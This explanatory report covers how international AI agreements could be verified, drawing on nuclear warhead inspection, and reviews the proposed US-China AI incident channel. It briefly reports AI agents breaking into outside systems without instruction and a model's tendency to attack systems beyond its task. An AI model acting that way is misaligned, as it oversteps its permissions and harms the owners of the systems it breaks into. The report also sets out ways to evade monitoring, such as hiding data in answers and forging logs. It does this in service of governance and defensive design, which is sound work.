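In negotiations for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at almost any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about US stealth technology and radar.

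In later talks the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, conceded in 1988 that no verification is absolute but said these provisions "get the job done" (quoted in Harack, Trager and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*).

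Soviet politics also changed, as Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that various kinds of domestic upheaval can make arms control possible, because a state that had expected its rival to cheat may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, also restricted what inspectors saw. They could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could put covers over them first. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

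Both treaties dealt mainly with missiles and other means of delivery. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* explains that negotiators avoided verifying the warheads themselves, partly because inspections might expose classified information. A treaty that covered warheads in storage would need a way to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing its design

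Radiation measurements can identify a warhead, but they also reveal how it works. An information barrier keeps the measurements inside a machine that displays only a green or a red light. The host must be sure that the machine leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green. The host would probably keep the machine between inspections, which would give the host opportunities to tamper with it.

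The machine could check for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, but the host would then know exactly what a fake needed to pass. Comparing each item with a reference warhead is harder to cheat. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed a way to make this comparison without recording any secrets. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. They explain it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number:

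1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. The two buckets in each pair hold the same large, random number of marbles.
2. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags.

Bob never learns how many marbles came from the bags, because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets. If Alice rigs one pair to hide a difference, Bob will miss it one time in ten. If they do the whole test twice, he will miss it both times only once in a hundred.

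Warhead inspection uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam passes through the item and forms an image on an array of detectors, much like an X-ray. Before the test, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. Suppose each detector should end at 5,000 counts, and a genuine warhead would let 1,800 neutrons reach one of them. The host loads that detector with 3,200. If the item is genuine, the inspector sees about 5,000 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. If someone has removed material and 2,100 neutrons get through, the detector shows 5,300. The extra 300 counts are unlikely to be due to chance, because random variation is only about √5,000 ≈ 71 counts.

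The host could try to cheat by preparing detectors to match a fake. To counter this, the inspector can choose at random which detector array to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the item being tested (Glaser, 2015). A fake then has a 50 per cent chance of passing each round and about a 3 per cent chance of passing five rounds.

In simulations of an early version, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) also reports good results from simulations. The Cosmos article *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* describes a later experiment in which Sébastien Philippe and colleagues compared real objects without revealing sensitive information.

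Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States were more cautious. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, raise three problems:

- The test shows only that items match. If the reference were an empty container, other empty containers would pass. Inspectors need separate evidence that the reference is a real warhead, and must keep track of it between inspections.
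- Each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors cannot repeat the test hundreds of times as a computer would.
- A failed test can leak the design. If the item is slightly out of place, the edges of its parts show up in the result. If the neutron beam never switches on, the inspector sees the whole negative.

### Replaying a training run

Researchers have proposed four main ways to check what AI chips are doing while protecting the owner's secrets.

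| Method | What it can prove | What the parties must trust | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training replay | The declared code and data produced this model | Whoever repeats the work | Storing snapshots and repeating part of the training | Tests on adapting existing models |
| Trusted hardware | A chip ran the agreed program | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Replacing chips that lack the features | On sale, but unproven against states |
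| Network taps | Traffic in and out matches the declared work | The physical security of the site | Storing the traffic | Detailed design and small pilots |
| Recomputed outputs | The declared model produced these answers | Whoever repeats the work | Repeating a sample of the answers | Small pilot |

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips regularly save snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would also keep a record of the code and data it used. An inspector could later repeat the declared training from one snapshot and check whether it led to the next.

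A replay will rarely match the original result exactly, because different chips round numbers in different orders. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, first measured how much honest replays vary, then rejected any replay that differed by more than that. They compared gradients, the calculations that determine how training changes a model. Their system detected all the kinds of cheating they tried, including skipped data and an attack designed to stay within the permitted variation. It saved evidence only every 2,000 steps and replayed a random selection of the stretches between, which added 14.3 per cent to the computation.

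Su and colleagues designed their system for a company that pays someone else to adapt an existing model, so the company already knows the starting model and the data. The system does not keep the data private during a dispute. Rival states would have to do the replay in a place where neither could copy the model.

Replay also doesn't show whether the same chips did other work, so an inspector has to add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 H100 chips could do about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. If the owner accounts for 95 per cent of that, the missing 5 per cent is about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A small error in estimating the chips' efficiency could therefore hide a training run of that size.

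### Trusted hardware

Some chips have a protected area whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip can sign a statement identifying the program running there, so someone elsewhere can check which program it is. Confidential computing relies on this feature.

A rival government would have to trust that the manufacturer had not hidden a back door and that nobody had extracted the signing key. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. New security features would also take years to design and then reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. Separate monitoring devices, however, can use older, simpler chips that both sides can inspect or make together. These devices might take only months to develop.

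Large models also don't fit in the protected areas of ordinary processors. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train the model on normal AI chips and record hashes of intermediate results. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the data can recalculate, but it is practically useless for reconstructing the data. A customer later picks a small part of the training, such as four layers of the network over three steps, and the protected area recomputes only that part. The customer learns whether the results match but never sees the model.

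This added modest overhead in tests on real hardware. However, Jin and colleagues assume that nobody can break into the protected area, which a state would try to do.

A mathematical zero-knowledge proof would not depend on a trusted chip, but it is far too slow for large models. Jin and colleagues cite a system that adds as much as 15 minutes for each token a 13-billion-parameter model produces. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about five days.

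### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway design for every data link between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The gateway would hash all the data that passed through it and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner kept the data. The verifier could later choose some hashes and ask for the matching data, which a secure facility would use to rerun the work.

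An owner might smuggle out the results of a hidden job by encoding them in the timing of its messages, or in header fields that normally hold arbitrary numbers. To prevent this, the gateway would change the timing and replace those numbers with random ones that both sides helped generate.

Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. A glass splitter in the optical fibre would give the owner a copy of everything the verifier received, so the owner could confirm that it contained only correct hashes. This would avoid the main difficulty with information barriers, which is that both sides have to trust the same machine.

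The gateway is meant to stop the results of a hidden job from leaving the site unnoticed, but it would not stop the job from running. It fails if the site has a secret transmitter or someone carries out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical security needed to prevent this to others.

They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Storage would add to the cost, because a 100-gigabit link at full capacity carries about a million gigabytes a day, and the owner would have to keep the data for as long as the agreement required.

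### Recomputing a sample of outputs

A company could get approval for one model and secretly use another. To detect this, a verifier could take a random sample of recorded requests, run them through the approved model and compare its answers with those customers received. Repeating 1 per cent of the work would add roughly 1 per cent to the computing bill.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the company would have to record the random numbers as well. Small rounding differences could still change a word, so the verifier would have to allow for them.

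A cheat could use that allowance to hide data in ordinary answers. Suppose a service produces 10 billion tokens a day and each could hide one bit. The cheat could smuggle out 1.25 gigabytes a day and would need 400 days to steal a 500-gigabyte model. If a stricter check reduced the hidden capacity to a hundredth of a bit per token, the theft would take more than a century, so even imperfect verification can make cheating impractical.

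### How many checks are enough

Suppose a forbidden job uses 2 per cent of a data centre's chips, and an inspector checks the logs of 150 chips chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them was running the job is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95 per cent.

The size of the data centre hardly matters. If it had 100,000 chips and the job used 2,000 of them (2 per cent), the inspector would still need only 150 checks. But a job that used 0.2 per cent of the chips would require about 1,500 checks, so inspectors will need to make more checks as training becomes more efficient.

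The calculation assumes that the inventory lists every chip and that the logs are genuine. The table shows what happens to the same 150 checks when either assumption fails.

| Situation | Chance of finding the job |
|---|---|
| Complete inventory and genuine logs | 95% |
| Half the job's chips are missing from the inventory | 78% |
| The owner has successfully forged the logs of nine-tenths of the job's chips | 26% |
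| All the job's chips are missing from the inventory | 0% |

More checks can make up for some forged logs, but no number of them will find a job that runs entirely on unlisted chips.

Honest owners would sometimes fail a check. Su and colleagues kept wrongful rejections below 0.5 per cent when the training settings stayed the same. But if each of 150 independent checks had a 0.5 per cent chance of rejecting honest work, an honest owner would fail at least one about 53 per cent of the time. The agreement would therefore need a rule for handling failed checks. If every failure led to a closer look at the model, an inspector could learn secrets through wrongful rejections, much as a failed warhead inspection can reveal part of the design.

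### Six layers and two pilots

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining six layers of verification:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. taps on the network between chips
3. sensors such as power meters, combined with replay of some of the work
4. protected channels for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. governments' own intelligence gathering

Each of the six layers is supposed to be able to expose a violation even if the others fail. If each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss it only 1.6 per cent of the time.

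The verification methods would probably not be fully independent of each other. The network taps and the power sensors may both need small, trusted groups of computers to analyse their data. A design flaw in those computers could defeat both, causing a common-mode failure in the verification system. Likewise, staff who are too loyal or frightened to contact a whistleblower programme may lie in interviews.

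The layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. The hardware layers will probably be possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress.

In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons.

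Their plan depends on a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. A developer would send its model there in encrypted form, the verifier would send secret tests, and only the results would come out. But a secret test could be designed to extract information about the model, and a developer that saw the test in advance could train the model to pass it. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to check the tests, and accept that such checks may never be perfect. They also say the data centre still needs a realistic plan.

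Engineers have begun to test parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is combining network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results even when a check fails.

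The companies want to prove claims such as "this compute is only being used for inference". Amodo has an interest in promoting the technology, and its post reports no results. Lucid's arrangement should provide better evidence, because the people attacking the system also decide what to test. Even a success would leave the problem of scaling from a few racks to a site with 100,000 chips, where a state might be trying to cheat.

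### Separating compliance from secrets

Daley argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely only on monitors' promises to ignore secrets. He also argued that the inspected state should be able to confirm what the other side received and kept. Daley calls this "filterability" and considers it unproven against a determined state.

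Even limited reports can reveal a lot when there are many of them. If a developer has to declare each large training run, the dates show how often it starts one. Reports of which chips are available may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine such reports with satellite images and job advertisements, or store them until it has better software to analyze them. States therefore must consider what a rival might learn from the data years later.

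This objection is strong against power meters because their readings contain traces of the work itself. It is weaker against hashes, because better analysis does not reveal the original data unless somebody breaks the underlying mathematics or can guess the data and check the guess against the hash. The number of hashes could still show how busy a site was. States could send reports on a fixed schedule or delay them until the information was less sensitive, but a delay would also slow detection.

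Ordinary inspections would also expose the secret locations of military chips. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built in containers. Inspectors would check a container and fit it with monitoring equipment, and the owner would then move it somewhere secret. The container would be hard to find, like a missile submarine, but its monitors could still report what its chips were doing.

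### Knowing which model ran

If these methods worked, a government could confirm that OpenAI was running the exact version of GPT-6 Astra that AISI had tested, with the same safeguards. This would stop a company from showing inspectors a safe model and selling a different one.

But it would not show that the approved model was safe. OpenAI's and AISI's tests gave conflicting results on how readily Astra attacks systems outside its task. Cryptography could prove that both results were genuine, but not which better predicted Astra's behaviour in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts that states could prove a model stayed below a set limit on compute or test score, and still have chosen a rule that did not prevent the harm they feared.

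Proving which model ran would not reveal a customer's purpose either. The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign used Claude, which Anthropic offered to customers, so recomputing the answers they received would only have confirmed that Claude produced them.

A warhead inspector only has to confirm that an item matches a genuine warhead, because everyone knows what a warhead does. The same check on a running AI model shows only that it will behave as the approved model would, which may include behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

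## The US-China incident channel and the call for an international AI verifier

Power meters, network taps and training replays can verify an agreement only if governments make one and let inspectors in. By early December 2026 the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but not to any limit on AI that an inspector could check.

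### Three years of talks

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, near San Francisco. Officials met again the next year in Switzerland, where the American delegation wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side treated this as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

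The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in both capitals. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They met again in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

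### What the two governments have promised

The US and China made their firmest commitments in September. The White House said in a fact sheet that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). China's foreign ministry described both in much the same terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said both leaders had adopted it, but the Chinese ministry still wrote "AI".

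US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads for the United States on relations with China. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to use the Shenzhen meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The public results of the meeting were vaguer. Xi said the two countries should do more to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its official account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in any major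 military operation. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

| Subject | What officials said | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Both governments announced it in September | Agreed in writing |
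| Incident channel | Both governments announced it in September | Agreed in writing, but without public details of how it will work |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it before the Shenzhen meeting | A topic for discussion, with no announced result |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent described an agreement after the meeting | A spoken account from one side |
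| Joint guardrails | Trump announced them after the meeting | An intention |

Neither government had publicly defined an incident or named the people who would staff the channel. Nothing in the table comes with verification.

The military promise is the most specific about how AI may be used, but also the least certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise appeared in no written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The article also asks whether an officer would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

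A rival could not easily check such a promise. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who approved a hundred recommendations an hour might technically keep the promise while deciding very little.

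### Why a warning matters

A state that finds another country's AI agent in its power grid may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website in 2026 without being told to, but the victims could not have known that from the intrusion alone. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in was not deliberate. He thought a hotline could help.

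The difficulty is that an attacker could also call and claim it was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials find an American company's agent in a hospital's computers, and think an accident and an attack equally likely. Washington then sends a message that it was an accident. If it would send that message after 90 per cent of accidents, but also as a lie after 30 per cent of attacks, the chance of an accident rises to

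0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75 per cent.

A message that arrives before China has noticed anything is much more convincing, because an attacker would rarely reveal a successful break-in. If the United States would send such a warning after 60 per cent of accidents but only 2 per cent of attacks, the chance that the incident was an accident rises to about 97 per cent.

Silence can also change what officials believe, sometimes wrongly. If Washington sent a message after 90 per cent of accidents and 30 per cent of attacks, as in the example, silence would lower Chinese officials' estimate of the chance of an accident from 50 per cent to 12.5 per cent. But Washington might be silent only because the company had told it nothing. If just 30 per cent of accidents led to a message, silence would be equally likely after an accident and an attack, and the estimate should stay at 50 per cent.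 A channel could therefore make a crisis worse if one government overestimates how much the other knows about its own companies.

The events of 2026 suggest that governments would overestimate this, since OpenAI itself was slow to notice both intrusions by its agents. After it found the Medicare breach, it waited weeks to warn Australia.

### A hypothetical alert

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an American company is testing an agent late one Saturday when it breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and disables the patient records. The table shows how the alert would travel under favourable conditions, in which the company notices within hours.

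| Time after the break-in | What happens | What the governments have not settled in public |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | A monitoring tool alerts an engineer, who stops the agent | Whether the company must report this, to whom and how soon |
| 7 hours | A US official reads the company's report and judges how serious it is | What counts as an incident, and how much harm requires a warning |
| 8 hours | A technical officer sends an alert to Beijing | Which office sends it, which office receives it, and whether someone is on duty at all hours |
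| 9 hours | Chinese staff read what the agent did and which machines it reached | How much the alert must reveal, and how the recipient must protect it |
| 11 hours | They compare the alert with the hospital's records | Whether they can ask for the company's logs or speak to its engineers |
| 12 hours | Officials decide whether to wake the two presidents | Which incidents must reach the leaders, and how quickly |
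| 14 hours | Beijing replies | How soon it must answer, and whether it may use the alert to justify sanctions or retaliation |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the US-China incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents at home. He adds that they would then have to agree when to notify each other and probably assign technical staff to the job. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

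In a real incident, the hospital might well be the first to notice. Chinese officials would ask US officials whether the agent was American, and US officials would have to ask US companies. If none of the companies had noticed anything, the honest answer would be "not as far as we know", which is also what an attacker would say. The channel therefore needs a procedure for questions as well as warnings, and a way for both sides to compare technical evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually did.

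A warning must also reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks that an AI channel could stay useful when tension is high, but that its survival would depend on how well each side protects sensitive information.

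### Proposals for an international verifier

Even a well-run channel would carry only what each government chose to send. In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Union went further in a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which asks the UN only to consider a body able to verify compliance. Such a body would need rules to check compliance against, but they need not all exist before it is created. Governments created the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of the inspection work it does today.

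The two leading AI powers have responded differently to a role for the UN. When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide, China's foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That position requires little of China until someone proposes to inspect a particular Chinese data centre. Trump, by contrast, has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he was willing to discuss guardrails with Xi.

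Other proposals would slow or stop development itself. A letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, had already drawn attention to the speed of AI development. A promise to slow down is hard to check because rivals see the models a company releases but not the ones it is still training.

The most ambitious proposal is a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that believes superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that could bring superintelligence closer or make compliance harder to verify.

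The limit on clusters is low enough that somebody who hid one just below it would gain little. At 40 per cent of their full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. But 16 chips draw only about 16 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect, so the treaty would depend mainly on tracking chips from the factory and finding the ones that owners already have. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

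### Turning promises into claims that inspectors can check

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers take a more gradual approach (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They examine how broad aims could become "concrete, checkable claims" and discuss three complementary ways to verify such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Oversight could plausibly include an inspector reading a company's incident files. Recomputing a sample of a model's answers could provide proof, and network taps or power meters could form part of the infrastructure.

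The table gives examples of how broad aims might become narrower claims.

| Aim | A claim that inspectors might check | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Contain runaway agents | The company stops a test within an hour of a serious alert | Incident files, interviews and surprise drills |
| Test models before release | The model on sale is the one that evaluators tested | Recomputed answers |
| Limit large training runs | No undeclared run exceeds 10^26 FLOP | Chip inventories, power readings and network taps |
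| Keep people in charge of military force | An officer approves every strike | None that a rival would probably accept |

The claims are narrower than the aims, which makes them easier to check. A company could stop every test within an hour and still miss an agent that never set off an alert. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, with help from governments and industry. Still, it is encouraging that Chinese and Western experts can discuss verification together, since in 2024 Chinese officials barely wanted to discuss the danger.

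### Why a leader might refuse limits

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Both governments therefore have a reason to distrust limits. The United States would give up a chance to extend its lead, while China might see an equal limit as a way to keep China permanently in second place.

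The risk of a shared disaster could change their minds. Suppose the leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race for a prize worth 100, and its rival has a 30 per cent chance. If the race is safe, it is worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the rival, and any deal that gave one more would give the other less. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, it is worth only 56 and 24. An agreement that avoided the disaster would preserve the full 100, and both would be better off with any split that gave the leader between 56 and 76.

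So the leading country can accept limits without losing out if the terms reflect its lead and both sides believe in the danger. Both must also be able to detect cheating, or each will suspect the other of benefiting from the deal while continuing to race. A government that thinks the chance of disaster is close to zero will still refuse. The alarm over Mythos suggests that beliefs about the danger can change quickly, though it only led the two governments to talk.

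Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes him more willing to allow talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May that US policymakers had almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI. The September agreement came four months later, which is a reason not to treat such forecasts as settled, though it is weaker evidence that either government would accept limits. McGuire suggested that the September summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

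The dispute over chips supports his view. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. After the trip, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. These events would confirm the suspicion of a Chinese official who already saw American safety proposals as a trap.

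### Countries outside the channel

A US-China incident channel would not have helped Australia with the Medicare breach. Most countries have no leading AI company, but their hospitals and banks are just as exposed to other countries' AI agents.

Some of them can at least regulate data centres on their own soil. They may lose part of that leverage, since Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. An international body could let these countries report an intrusion and ask who was responsible. It could also warn every country that used the same vulnerable software, whereas two rivals might prefer to keep that warning to themselves.

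An international verifier would have little to inspect without the United States and China, so an incident channel between the two may be a necessary start. They could publish their definition of an incident and their alert format so that other governments could copy them.

### Starting with promises that are easy to check

Many supporters of the talks accept that a treaty is a long way off and argue for smaller steps. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson says even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation.

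Some modest promises would need almost no separate verification. If each government promised to acknowledge an alert within an hour, the sender would know at once whether the other had kept its word. Operators of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour for this reason. AI officials could also practise with invented incidents to check whether a warning reaches the right person outside working hours.

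A promise to report every serious incident is harder to check, but a victim could estimate how well the other side was keeping it. Suppose China's own security teams found 20 serious intrusions by American agents, and the United States had independently reported 12 of them. China could infer that the United States was reporting roughly 60 per cent of such incidents. This method would require no inspectors and reveal no new secrets. However, the estimate would be too low if American companies were best at monitoring the intrusions that China found hard to detect, and it would be unreliable if there were only a few incidents a year.

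Small steps can take a long time to lead to larger ones. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but it took them another 24 years to sign a nuclear treaty with inspectors at missile bases. AI is changing too fast to wait that long. Governments could also point to the channel as proof that they are dealing with the problem, and put off harder measures.

That risk is a reason to set deadlines for the next steps rather than to reject the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. By then they could name the office at each end of the channel, define what counts as an incident and set a time limit for replies, all without reducing either country's AI capability.
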